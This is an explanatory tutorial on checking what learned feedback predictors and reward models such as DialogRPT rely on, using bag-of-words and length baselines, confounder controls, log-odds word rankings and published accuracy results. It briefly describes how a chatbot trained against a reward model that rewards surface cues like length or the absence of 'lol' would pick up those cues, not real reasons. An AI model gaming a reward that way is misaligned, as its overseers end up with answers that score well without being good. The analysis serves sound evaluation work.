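# Using bag-of-words baselines to check what a learned feedback predictor relies on

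## What is a feedback predictor, and why compare it with a model that only counts words?

A feedback predictor is a model trained to predict how people will react to a text, for example with votes, replies or clicks. Suppose a forum post about a slow computer gets two replies: "lol, awesome" and "Check the fan, because a processor slows down when it overheats". A decent predictor will probably score the second reply higher, and the forum's readers will probably vote the same way. This agreement doesn't show what the predictor relied on. Its score may depend on the explanation in the second reply, or it may have learned only that replies containing "lol" get few votes.

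An easy first check is to build a second model that only counts words and measure how often it picks the reply that readers preferred. If it does nearly as well as the predictor, the predictor's accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned to weigh reasons.

The question matters because people use these predictors to rank posts and replies. X, formerly Twitter, says its main feed uses a neural network to predict the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, then ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced DialogRPT, a family of models that rank replies by the votes and answers they are predicted to get on Reddit.

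A feedback predictor can also serve as a reward model, which scores text so that another model can be trained to write higher-scoring answers or have its best ones selected. In the simplest arrangement, a chatbot writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model that estimates the chance of a heart reaction to a chatbot's message. More often, developers train the reward model on preference data, in which people compare answers to the same prompt (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Either way, a bad rule in the reward model affects the chatbot's answers. If the only rule is to lower the score for "lol", a chatbot trained on the scores will stop writing "lol" but won't learn to give reasons.

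### Learning from pairs

The usual training method starts from two texts, A and B, that answer the same post or prompt, together with a record of which one people preferred. The model outputs a single number for each text, its score h, and a fixed rule turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(h_A − h_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning, and a large gap makes the higher-scoring reply almost certain to win. Suppose the reply about the fan scores 1.2 and "lol, awesome" scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the fan reply has about a 73% chance of winning under the model. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into chances of winning.

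Training then lowers a penalty, −log σ(h_winner − h_loser), averaged over all the pairs. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the fan reply won and 1.31 if "lol, awesome" won. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so confident mistakes change the model most. Gao and colleagues used this penalty for Reddit replies, and Lambert gives the same one for ordinary reward models.

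The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 73%. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. If every training pair consists of two replies to the same post, the pairs also don't determine how scores under one post compare with scores under another.

The formula also does not include the reason A won. Any feature of the text that widens the gap in the right direction lowers the penalty, whether that feature is the explanation about overheating or the absence of "lol".

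Researchers usually report two measures of how well the finished model predicts. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the text that received more feedback; guessing gives 50%. Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Its common form, Spearman's ρ, is 1 when the model's order matches the order by feedback exactly, −1 when it is the exact reverse, and around 0 when the two orders have no consistent relation. Without ties the formula is

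ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks.

If four replies received 40, 25, 9 and 2 votes and the model swaps the top two, it gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%, and ρ is 0.8. If it instead ranks the most popular reply last and keeps the others in order, it gets three of the six pairs right, which is no better than guessing. ρ falls to −0.2, because squaring the rank differences penalizes one large misplacement more than several small ones. The two measures can therefore disagree a little about the same model. Neither depends on how the model arrived at its order.

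### What a word count leaves out

A bag-of-words baseline is a simple predictor that uses only which words a text contains and how often each appears. It ignores word order, so "This is useful, not hard" and "This is hard, not useful" get the same score. It also ignores the text being answered, so the advice about the fan gets the same score under a post about a slow computer as under one about a fallen cake. A length baseline is even simpler and uses only the length of the text.

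These limits make the baseline useful for comparison. A model needs word order to follow an argument, and it needs the question to judge whether an answer fits. The baseline has neither, so a large neural network could match its accuracy without using them.

The check addresses the concern that a feedback predictor may rely on surface cues. A surface cue is a feature that predicts feedback but could be added or removed without changing a text's substance, such as an interjection, greeting, link marker, punctuation mark or length. Content is the claims, questions, reasons and resources in a text. In a reply that gives advice, "lol" is a surface cue because the advice is the same without it, while "overheats" is content because the advice depends on it. A bag of words includes both kinds of word, so a baseline that predicts feedback well doesn't necessarily rely on surface cues.

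Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general case for such baselines in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Adapting a maxim from animal psychology, they advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. One way to check is to test a second model that has no access to the features one hopes the first relies on. They add that a strong baseline does not prove that the neural network lacks the ability.

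### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a predictor on examples it did not see in training. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of replies from a forum and sets aside 1,000 at random for testing. When only one reply in a pair contains "lol", that reply loses seven times out of ten. Because the developer chose the test pairs at random, the rule "bet against lol" will work about as well on them as on the training pairs. It would also work about as well on a new random sample from the same forum, however large.

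Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A program can sort the pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and all three rules pass a test made of similar pictures. The rules give different answers only on pictures that break the pattern, such as one with a star in a moon's place.

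Training may not favour the most reliable feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that which features a model uses depends on both how well they predict the label and how easily the model can extract them from the input. A single interjection is among the easiest text features to extract, while a good reason is harder to extract because it can take many forms.

Many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on quite different information. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and it is the starting point of *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018). If replies with "lol" hardly ever give reasons, then a model that relies only on "lol" and a model that relies only on reasons will agree on nearly every pair. They disagree on replies like "lol, check the fan, because a processor slows down when it overheats",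 and the test set may contain almost none of those.

### What is in the data, what the model uses, what people value

"Replies with *lol* get fewer votes", "the predictor penalises *lol*" and "people dislike *lol*" are separate claims. It is easy to infer each from the one before, but each needs its own evidence.

The claim about votes concerns dataset correlation, which is an association between a cue and the feedback in the data, whether or not a model uses it. Anyone with the replies and votes can check the claim by counting, and a bag-of-words baseline is a systematic way to count.

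The claim about the predictor concerns model reliance, which is how much a trained model's score changes because a cue is present. Checking it requires changing the input and measuring how the score changes. Fisher and colleagues use the same term for a related measure, the factor by which a model's error grows when a variable is scrambled so that it carries no information about the outcome. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means the error doubles.

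Even with a very simple model, a feature can correlate with the predictions without the model relying on it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then used two methods to divide credit for the predictions among the features. The first, based on the model alone, gave body mass index no credit because the model never received it. The second also took account of correlations in the data, and it gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model did receive.

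Chen and colleagues regard neither answer as a mistake. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the patterns in the data, and hardly at all about the model used to find them. A developer about to train a chatbot against a predictor is in the loan applicant's position, because the developer needs to know what changes that predictor's score. A word-count model fitted to votes doesn't use the predictor, so it gives the biologist's kind of answer. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a way to estimate feature importance without access to the model, and it acknowledges that its explanations can likewise aim only to be true to the data.

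Feedback is only indirect evidence of what people value. A reader may love a joke and scroll on without voting, and an infuriating claim can draw fifty replies from people who wish nobody had posted it. Han and colleagues describe heart reactions as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' satisfaction directly. So a predictor could forecast votes perfectly, and for good reasons, and still be a poor guide to what is worth writing.

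### Confounders

Even the simplest of these claims, that a word is associated with more or fewer votes, is easy to misread, because a word can predict votes without influencing anyone. This can happen when a confounder, such as the time of posting or the community, affects both the wording and the feedback.

A post's score can vary with the time of day, for example. Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, studied picture posts on Reddit, where a post's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. In a forum for cute animals, posts made at six in the morning, US Eastern time, averaged about 64, and posts made at seven averaged about 93. If people who post at seven write "good morning" more often, the phrase will predict a higher score, even though adding it to an evening post wouldn't raise that post's score.

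Differences between communities produce the same effect. Words like "oven" appear in cooking forums and "theorem" in mathematics forums, so if the cooking forum has a hundred times as many voters, "oven" will seem to make posts popular. A neural predictor trained on the same posts can learn the same false association, so its agreement with the word-counting model doesn't confirm that the word itself matters.

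The standard remedy is to compare similar posts. Hessel and colleagues paired posts from the same community that appeared close together in time, on average 15 seconds apart in the two busiest forums they examined. Both posts in a pair face much the same audience, and posting time can no longer explain why one did better.

Pairing posts from the same forum and the same minute doesn't remove every confounder. People who already have a following start with an advantage, and a few early votes can attract more. Hessel and colleagues considered also requiring both posts to be by the same person, but in the largest forum they would have had to discard at least 75% of the posts, which came from people who had posted only once or had deleted their accounts. Paired posts may therefore still differ in who wrote them, and a popular member's favorite phrase will look like a cause of votes that the member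 would have received anyway.

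## How is a bag-of-words baseline built, and how should its word list be read?

The simplest bag-of-words baseline scores each word by the average feedback on replies containing it, then scores a new reply by averaging the scores of its words. Gao and colleagues compared their Reddit predictor with a baseline of this kind. A more common method uses regression to fit weights for all the words at once. Both methods give each word a number, and the resulting list is easy to misread.

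### Averaging

Raw votes would let the busiest threads dominate the averages, so this recipe uses ranks. If a post has m replies and one of them comes i-th by votes, counting the most popular as 1, its score is

1 − i/m

A word's score is the mean score of the training replies that contain it. A new reply's predicted score is the mean score of its words, excluding any that never occurred in training.

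Suppose the post about a slow computer gets four replies:

| Reply | Votes | Score from rank | Score from its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| check the fan | 40 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| try a new fan | 25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| lol check youtube | 9 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| lol same | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |

"Fan" occurs in the top two replies, so it scores (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625. "Check" scores 0.5 and "lol" scores 0.125. Every other word occurs once and takes its reply's score, so "the" scores 0.75. The baseline's prediction for the top reply is the average of its word scores, (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.625)/3, or about 0.63. If someone writes "lol check the fan", the baseline predicts 0.5, so adding "lol" lowers the prediction for the same advice by about 0.13.

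The baseline orders all four replies correctly, which is unsurprising because its word list comes from those same replies. The highest-scoring word on the list is "the", only because it happened to occur once, in the winning reply. With a million replies, "the" would occur in nearly all of them, and its score would be close to the overall average. But thousands of other words would still occur only once or twice, and some of those would top the list by luck.

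The formula also gives words from large threads higher average scores just because the threads are large. The worst reply always scores 0, but the best scores 0.5 in a thread of two replies and 0.99 in a thread of a hundred. Using (m − i)/(m − 1) instead fixes this, because the average score is then 0.5 in a thread of any size.

### Regression on pairs

Averaging scores each word without accounting for the other words in the reply, while regression estimates all the word weights together. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used regression as a baseline for predicting which of two headlines for the same Upworthy article got the higher click rate.

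Each text becomes a vector x, a long row of numbers with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Most entries are zero. The model holds a second row, w, with a weight for every word, and a text's score w·x is the sum of each entry times its weight. For two texts,

P(A beats B) = σ(w·(x_A − x_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with w·x as the score h. A word that both texts use equally often has no effect on the difference between their scores.

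The entries are usually TF-IDF values, which are term frequency multiplied by inverse document frequency. Term frequency is how often the word occurs in the text. Inverse document frequency is ln(1/d), where d is the share of all texts that contain the word. A word found in 90% of texts gets a factor of about 0.1, and a word found in 1% gets 4.6. Jung and An also reduce the effect of repetition with sublinear term frequency, which replaces a count of c with 1 + ln c, so a word used four times counts as 2.4 instead of 4.

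Because this scaling makes a rare word's entry larger, a weight of 0.5 on a rare word moves the score far more than the same weight on a common one. Multiplying each weight by the size of that word's typical entry makes the two words comparable.

Jung and An's vocabulary includes two-word units as well as single words. The two-word units let the model distinguish "This is useful, not hard" from "This is hard, not useful", because only the second contains "not useful". Such a baseline uses word order only between neighbouring words, and it still can't capture how an argument develops from one sentence to the next.

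Software settings also affect which words can appear in the list. By default, scikit-learn, a Python library often used for this job, drops punctuation and one-character words. The list then omits "I", "7" and the question mark, which are the kind of surface cue the baseline is meant to find.

With thousands of units and only a few thousand pairs, the regression could fit its training data almost perfectly by giving huge weights to words that occurred once. Regularisation discourages this by adding a charge for large weights to the usual penalty. With A as the winner of each pair, training lowers

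−Σ log σ(w·(x_A − x_B)) + λ Σ w²

where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over words. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Replacing w² with the absolute value |w| gives L1 regularisation, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so leaves a shorter list. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, used L1 to predict which of two replies had changed a poster's mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A short list has its own trap. If "lol" and "haha" tend to occur in the same replies, L1 may keep one and drop the other, so a word missing from the list can still predict votes.

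Developers usually pick λ by cross-validation. They divide the training pairs into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been tested once, and keep the λ with the best average result. Before cross-validation, they remove the rarest words by setting a minimum count. Jung and An required a unit to occur in at least two texts, while Tan and colleagues dropped words that occurred five times or fewer.

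### Choosing the test data

Each thread should go entirely to training or entirely to testing. Replies in one thread share a topic, an audience and often a running joke, and one reply can belong to several pairs. If reply A beat B and C in the training pairs, a model that has learned A's words will probably pick A over D in the test pairs, even if it has learned nothing that holds in other threads. Jung and An kept all the headlines from one experiment on the same side of the split. For cross-validation, Tan and colleagues kept all pairs of replies to the same original poster in the same fold.

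Splitting by date as well makes the test stricter. Mentioning a celebrity might attract votes for a month and none afterwards, and a random split puts threads from that month in both the training and test sets. Jung and An trained on headlines from before October 2014 and tested on later ones. Tan and colleagues held out roughly the last four months of discussions.

Lower accuracy on later data can come from having less training data, even if the words are still predictive. In one experiment, Jung and An trained a classifier, built on numerical summaries of whole headlines, only on pairs from before late June 2013, and tested it on headlines from 2015. Its accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower than when it was trained on all the data. Training on an equally small random sample of recent pairs lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the remaining 1.4 points were within the noise, so most of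 the loss seems to have come from having less data.

Everything the developer estimates or tunes, including the vocabulary, the document frequencies and λ, should come from the training data. If the developer checks the test set repeatedly and keeps whatever scores well, the test set gradually becomes training data. Tan and colleagues limited themselves to one run on their test set.

The baseline and the neural predictor should also be tested on the same pairs. According to the *DialogRPT* code page, Microsoft Research validates its upvote model only on pairs of replies at least 20 votes apart, to reduce noise, but doesn't require this gap in the training pairs. Jung and An used only pairs with a statistically clear difference in click rate, and a third of their test experiments had no such pair. Clear cases are presumably easier than close ones, so a baseline tested on all pairs would look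 worse than an equally good predictor tested only on clear ones.

### An average is not an effect

Suppose a forum has 200 replies, and longer ones do better:

| | With a link | Without a link | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 40 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Short replies | 10 | 110 | 0.4 |

In each row, replies with and without a link have the same mean score, so a link makes no difference at a given length. But the averaging recipe ignores length, so it gives replies with links a mean of (40 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4)/50 = 0.56 and replies without them a mean of (40 × 0.6 + 110 × 0.4)/150 = 0.453. The link marker would therefore rank high on the word list, and someone reading the list might start adding links to short replies, which wouldn't raise their scores.

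The gap arises entirely because replies with links are more often long. Of the replies with links, 80% are long, compared with about 27% of the others. Long replies score 0.2 higher, and multiplying 0.2 by the difference in shares gives the gap of 0.107.

A regression that includes length removes it. Fit

score = a + b × link + c × long

where "link" and "long" are 1 if the reply has the property and 0 if not. The best fit is a = 0.4, b = 0 and c = 0.2, and it reproduces all four groups exactly.

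This worked because length was the only confounder and the regression included it. But adjusting for length can also remove part of the real effect of links. If people who add a link go on to explain what it says, the added length is part of how links help, and the regression would wrongly count that part as an effect of length alone.

### A length baseline and a few named features

A bag-of-words baseline needs a length baseline for comparison, because many words are more likely to appear in longer texts. On ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues could pick the successful opening reply about 60% of the time from word count alone, and their bag-of-words baseline did about equally well. The words that their baseline linked to success might therefore be mostly words that people use when they write at length.

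Tan and colleagues checked whether word patterns only reflected length by cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The length baseline's accuracy fell to 50% because the two replies were now equally long. Some word patterns reversed; for example, successful replies had contained more positive words than unsuccessful ones, but contained fewer after the cut. Successful replies still had more links. The researchers warn that cutting can remove a large part of a reply, so a pattern that disappears may still be real, but one that survives must reflect something besides length.

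A length baseline can also make a good predictor look worse than it is. In Jung and An's data on short videos, a model that used only length told highly liked videos from little-liked ones 68.6% of the time. A language model trained on the likes did so 71.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. But among videos matched on length, the length model did no better than guessing, and the language model scored about 15 points higher.

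The other companion is a regression on a few features the researcher names in advance. Jung and An used seven: second-person words, first-person words, question marks, digits, negation, length and emphasis. With so few features, each weight is estimated from many texts and is easy to interpret.

Named features can also combine evidence that a word count splits across many words. In Jung and An's data, the correlation between a headline having a digit and winning was 0.11, but the correlation between having a digit and being picked by the TF-IDF baseline was only 0.05. This is probably because a word count treats "12", "23" and "47" as unrelated words, each too rare to get much weight. The long word list is still useful for finding cues that nobody thought to include in a short list of features.

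### Rare words and common words

Sorting thousands of words by a raw average or weight tends to put odd words at the top. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) studied this problem in *Fightin’ Words*, using US Senate speeches on abortion to look for the words that distinguish Republicans from Democrats.

In one comparison of Republican and Democratic speech, researchers first subtracted each word's share of one party's speech from its share of the other's. "The" came out as one of the most Republican words and "to" as the most Democratic, because very common words produce large differences by chance. When they used ratios instead, rare words produced large values by chance. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which makes sense given how the party argues about abortion, but the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's. A word that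 only one party used has an infinite ratio.

Two common fixes don't help much. Deleting function words removes "her", which Monroe and colleagues consider plainly political in this debate. Setting a minimum count still leaves the list full of the rarest words allowed. If a word must occur ten times, the list fills with words that occurred about ten times.

Their remedy uses the logarithm of the odds ratio and adds imaginary occurrences of every word, called a prior. To adapt it to votes, compare the replies that won their pairs with those that lost. If a word occurs y_W times among the n_W words of the winners and y_L times among the n_L words of the losers, then

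δ = ln[(y_W + α) / (n_W + α₀ − y_W − α)] − ln[(y_L + α) / (n_L + α₀ − y_L − α)]

Here α₀ is the total number of imaginary words added to each side, and α is this word's share of them. The prior is informative when the shares come from ordinary usage, such as the forum as a whole, so that "the" gets many imaginary occurrences and "overheats" very few. The uncertainty in δ has a variance of roughly

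1/(y_W + α) + 1/(y_L + α)

and dividing δ by the square root of this gives a z-score. Ranking by z requires a word to have both a sizeable difference and enough occurrences to support it.

Suppose winners and losers have 10,000 words each and α₀ is 1,000. "Fan" occurs 150 times among the winners and 100 times among the losers, with α = 1. "Undervolt" occurs four times among the winners and never among the losers, with α = 0.2. The raw odds ratio for "undervolt" is infinite, so it would rank first by that measure. The prior reduces its δ to 3.0, which is still far above the 0.4 for "fan". But because "undervolt" occurs only four times, its variance is over 5 and its z is only 1.3. "Fan" has a z of 3.2, so it ranks first by z.

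In the Senate speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the twenty most Republican words and added words such as "infant" and "brutal". Ready-made code often doesn't use an informative prior. The basic example for *fightin_words*, a Python package for the method, gives every word the same prior of 0.05, and so does the example in topica's *Distinguishing words*. The z-score still keeps rare words from dominating the list, but a flat prior is much less effective at limiting common ones.

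Monroe and colleagues argue against using a classifier to find such words, because it treats party as depending on word choice, when party is what influences word choice. This objection doesn't apply to votes, since people vote on a reply after it is written. But the log-odds method scores each word separately and doesn't adjust for length, so it would flag the link marker in the earlier example, just as the averages did.

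### Testing thousands of words

Analysts commonly call a word significant if its z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time by chance. In a list of 10,000 words unrelated to votes, about 500 would pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 10,000 words the threshold becomes about 4.6, so "fan", at 3.2, no longer passes. Tan and colleagues applied this correction to their features. Jung and An used Holm's version, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Holm's method protects equally well against false positives and never finds fewer results than Bonferroni. Both are strict enough to discard many real but modest associations, so a word that fails may still matter.

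No correction helps if the z-scores are already too large. The variance formula counts every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, but one person explaining a repair may write "fan" thirty times in a single thread. Benoit argues that in a model of political speeches, standard errors that rely on the bag-of-words assumption are probably too small. His alternative is a block bootstrap, which draws whole sentences at random with replacement, recalculates the result for each sample, and measures how much it varies. For forum replies, the natural block is the thread. If the high score for "fan" depends on one thread, it will drop sharply in the samples that leave that thread out.

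## What did word counts show about a model trained on Reddit votes and replies?

Gao and colleagues compared a neural predictor, DialogRPT, with a word-count baseline and a length baseline on Reddit feedback. They also published the words with the highest and lowest average scores. These lists describe the Reddit data, and only one small test connects them to DialogRPT.

### Three kinds of feedback

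A Reddit discussion branches like a tree because people can answer the original post or any reply. For each reply, Gao and colleagues recorded Width, the number of direct replies it received; Depth, the length of the conversation that followed; and Updown, its upvotes minus its downvotes.

A reply can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose someone under the post about the slow computer asks which cheap laptops people like, and twelve people each name one, with no further replies. The question has a Width of 12 and a Depth of 1. If instead one person had objected to the question and the two had argued for twelve turns, it would have a Width of 1 and a Depth of 12. Either way, it could have many upvotes or none.

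Gao and colleagues trained a separate network for each signal, using 133 million pairs of replies in total. Each network started as a copy of DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations to write replies.

They chose the pairs to limit confounding. Both replies in a pair answer the same text, so they share a topic and a community, and were posted at most an hour apart. One reply must also have clearly more feedback than the other. Besides the 20-vote minimum for Updown test pairs, the code from Microsoft Research sets a minimum gap of 4 for Width and Depth and requires the two replies in every test pair to be well apart in rank. The accuracies below are therefore for pairs with a clear difference in feedback.

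An hour is still a long time in a busy thread, and far longer than the gap within most of Hessel and colleagues' pairs. A reply posted after five minutes can collect votes from readers who never see one posted fifty minutes later, and people who reply early may write differently from people who reply late. The pairing rules also don't control for differences between the two replies' authors.

### The words at the top and bottom

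Words with high averages for at least one signal include "url" (a placeholder for a web address), "anyone", "why", "hey" and "our". Words with low averages include "lol", "wow", "nice", "thanks" and "upvote". Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that interjections and other bare reactions draw little feedback, while replies that ask or offer something draw more.

"Why" and "anyone" fit this reading well because they often appear in questions, which people tend to answer. Other words fit it less well. "Hey" is only a greeting, and it isn't obvious what "our" contributes. "Thanks" usually closes an exchange, so it could get few answers even if people like being thanked.

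The low-scoring words "lol", "wow", "nice" and "thanks" can each be a whole reply. If very short replies get little feedback regardless of their content, these words will have low averages even if the words themselves make no difference.

Averaging word scores makes it hard to separate the effect of interjections from the effect of reply length, because each word has more influence on the prediction in a short reply. If "lol" has a score of 0.3 and every other word has 0.5, the baseline predicts 0.4 for "lol same" but 0.48 for a ten-word reply containing one "lol". Interjections therefore lower the baseline's prediction mostly in short replies, which would get low predictions from a length baseline anyway.

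### How well each predictor did

The table gives pairwise accuracy for each signal on 5,000 test pairs.

| Predictor | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.488 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.571 | 0.557 | 0.560 |
| Length | 0.595 | 0.543 | 0.531 |
| Words | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.571 |
| DialogRPT | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.683 |

On Width, the bag-of-words baseline is only 0.001 more accurate than the length baseline. The standard error of an accuracy near 0.6 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000), or about 0.007, so the two baselines are effectively tied. At least for this signal, the finding about interjections may therefore reflect how short the replies are.

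The tie doesn't prove that the word scores are only a stand-in for length, because two predictors can be right equally often but about different pairs. The word baseline might get some pairs of equally long replies right and get wrong some pairs that length gets right, and the totals could still match. Comparing replies of equal length, as Tan and colleagues did, would show whether the word scores predict anything that length doesn't.

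For Depth and Updown, the word baseline is about 0.04 better than the length baseline. The standard error of that difference is about 0.01 if the two baselines' errors are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to make the same errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The words carry some information about votes and long conversations that length doesn't. We can't tell from the totals which words carry it, and "why" and "anyone" could contribute much more than "lol".

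The table's other two baselines use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The ordinary perplexity baseline picks the reply that a reply-writing model predicts better from the post, though a very predictable reply can still get no votes. This baseline does barely better than guessing on Width and Depth, and its 0.488 on Updown is within two standard errors of guessing.

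Reverse perplexity measures how easily the program could guess the post from the reply. "Check the fan" makes a post about an overheating computer easier to guess, while "Me too!" could follow almost anything. This neural measure does better, with accuracies between 0.557 and 0.571, but the word baseline, which never receives the post, beats it on every signal. The baseline's lead of 0.011 on Updown could be luck, but its leads of 0.025 on Width and 0.027 on Depth probably aren't.

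DialogRPT outperforms the word baseline by about 16 percentage points on Width and 11 on the other two signals. It must therefore be using more than average word scores, though not necessarily the content of the replies.

It is also unclear how much of the post the network uses. The training settings that Microsoft Research lists limit the input to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software removes the beginning of longer inputs. When the post is long, the network may receive the whole reply but only the last few words of the post.

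### A textbook, a link and "Me too!"

Gao and colleagues illustrate the network's scores with several replies to the post "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), including "Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it." and "Me too!" In the example that Microsoft Research gives with the code, the Updown network scores the textbook reply 0.613 and "Me too!" 0.111. The paper gives 0.171 for "Me too!", which doesn't change the order.

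Most people would agree that the offer of a textbook is a better reply than "Me too!". It also contains "url" and "anyone", which both count in its favour on the word lists, and it is longer, with ten words rather than two. A network that relied on any one of quality, listed words or length would rank it higher.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the link marker was responsible by deleting "(URL)" from the sentence and scoring it again. They report that the score dropped only slightly. Deleting the marker tests the network itself, and it leaves most of the offer in place, since the sentence still mentions a free textbook.

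The result is still weak evidence. It concerns one sentence, and the paper doesn't report the score after the deletion, so readers can't tell how large a drop "slightly" means. The word baseline, which only counts words, would pass the same test. If "url" has a word score of 0.7 and the other nine words average 0.5, the baseline predicts 0.52 with the marker and 0.50 without it, which is also a slight drop. Stronger evidence would require repeating the deletion on many replies and comparing the drops with those from other edits.

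Microsoft Research gives another example, in which DialoGPT writes replies to "Can we restart 2020?" and the Updown network ranks them. These are the ten replies shown:

| Reply | Score | Words |
|---|---|---|
| I think we should go back to the beginning, and start from the beginning. | 0.431 | 14 |
| I think I'll just sit here and wait for 2020 | 0.429 | 10 |
| Yeah, let's just start from the beginning | 0.377 | 7 |
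| I think we should just give up and let the year just pass. | 0.323 | 13 |
| Yes. We can. | 0.304 | 3 |
| Yes, we can. | 0.302 | 3 |
| It's been a while since we've seen a good reboot. | 0.283 | 10 |
| I'm up for it | 0.174 | 4 |
| I'm down | 0.168 | 2 |
| I think so, yes. | 0.153 | 4 |

The four highest-scoring replies average 11 words, and the other six average about 4. Spearman's ρ between score and length is about 0.65. That would be a strong correlation in a large sample, but ten replies from a demonstration can't establish it.

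Length clearly isn't the only thing that affects the score. "I think so, yes." is a word longer than "Yes, we can." but gets half the score, and the ten-word joke about a reboot scores below both versions of "Yes, we can". Those two versions also happen to test the effect of a small edit, since they differ only in punctuation and a capital letter, and their scores differ by 0.002.

The example does show why someone would want such a ranker. DialoGPT gave "Yes, we can." the highest probability of the ten replies and "I'm down" the second highest. Both are natural but give the other person very little to respond to, and the ranker moved both down the list.

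### A predictable signal that counted against a reply

DialogRPT predicts Width more accurately than either of the other signals, but this does not make predicted Width the most useful score for choosing a chatbot's replies. It received a negative weight when Gao and colleagues fitted a combination of the scores to human preferences.

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the combined formula as

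score = (Updown + 0.48 × Depth − 0.50 × Width) × (relevance + human-likeness) / 2

Each term is the output of a network. The relevance network learned to distinguish the actual reply to a post from a random one, and the human-likeness network learned to distinguish a person's reply from a machine's. If both networks score a reply at 0.8, and its predicted Width rises by 0.2 while nothing else changes, the combined score falls by 0.50 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08.

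The negative weight on Width lowers the combined score when Width rises and Updown and Depth stay the same. In practice the three are likely to rise together, and if each rises by 0.2 in the example, the combined score goes up by about 0.16. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that people dislike every reply that gets many answers. A question like "anyone else?" might have high Width without matching votes or Depth, since many people can answer it in a word without starting a longer conversation.

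Gao and colleagues report that their combined ranking agreed with crowd workers' preferences better than the baselines did. So the feedback scores were useful for choosing replies, but only after human judgments had determined how to use them. A developer could not have learned from the Reddit data alone that Width should be subtracted.

### Later tests against human ratings

Researchers soon began using DialogRPT to judge chatbots automatically. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 automatic measures, including DialogRPT, on ten datasets of conversations rated by people. Nine of the datasets have ratings for single replies. Spearman's ρ between DialogRPT's scores and these ratings was indistinguishable from zero on four datasets, between 0.15 and 0.21 on three, and 0.33 and 0.53 on the other two.

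The 0.53 comes from a dataset that mixes replies by people with replies by an older kind of program, so DialogRPT's human-likeness network may account for part of that result. Four other measures agreed with the raters more closely on the same dataset.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, checked whether simple properties of a reply could explain such scores. They chose length and perplexity because neither measures how well a reply suits the conversation. On all three of their conversation datasets, DialogRPT's score correlated more strongly with the length of the reply than with its human rating:

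| Dataset | Correlation with human rating | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | −0.033 | 0.086 |
| TopicalChat | 0.117 | 0.272 |
| DailyDialog | 0.025 | 0.359 |

This doesn't prove that the networks rely on length, because longer replies might be better and the networks might have learned to detect what makes them better. But then the score should also agree with the ratings, and on DailyDialog it hardly does. Durmus and colleagues also found that a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with the raters on TopicalChat better than any of the trained measures they tested. They recommend that researchers routinely compare new measures with simple ones like these.

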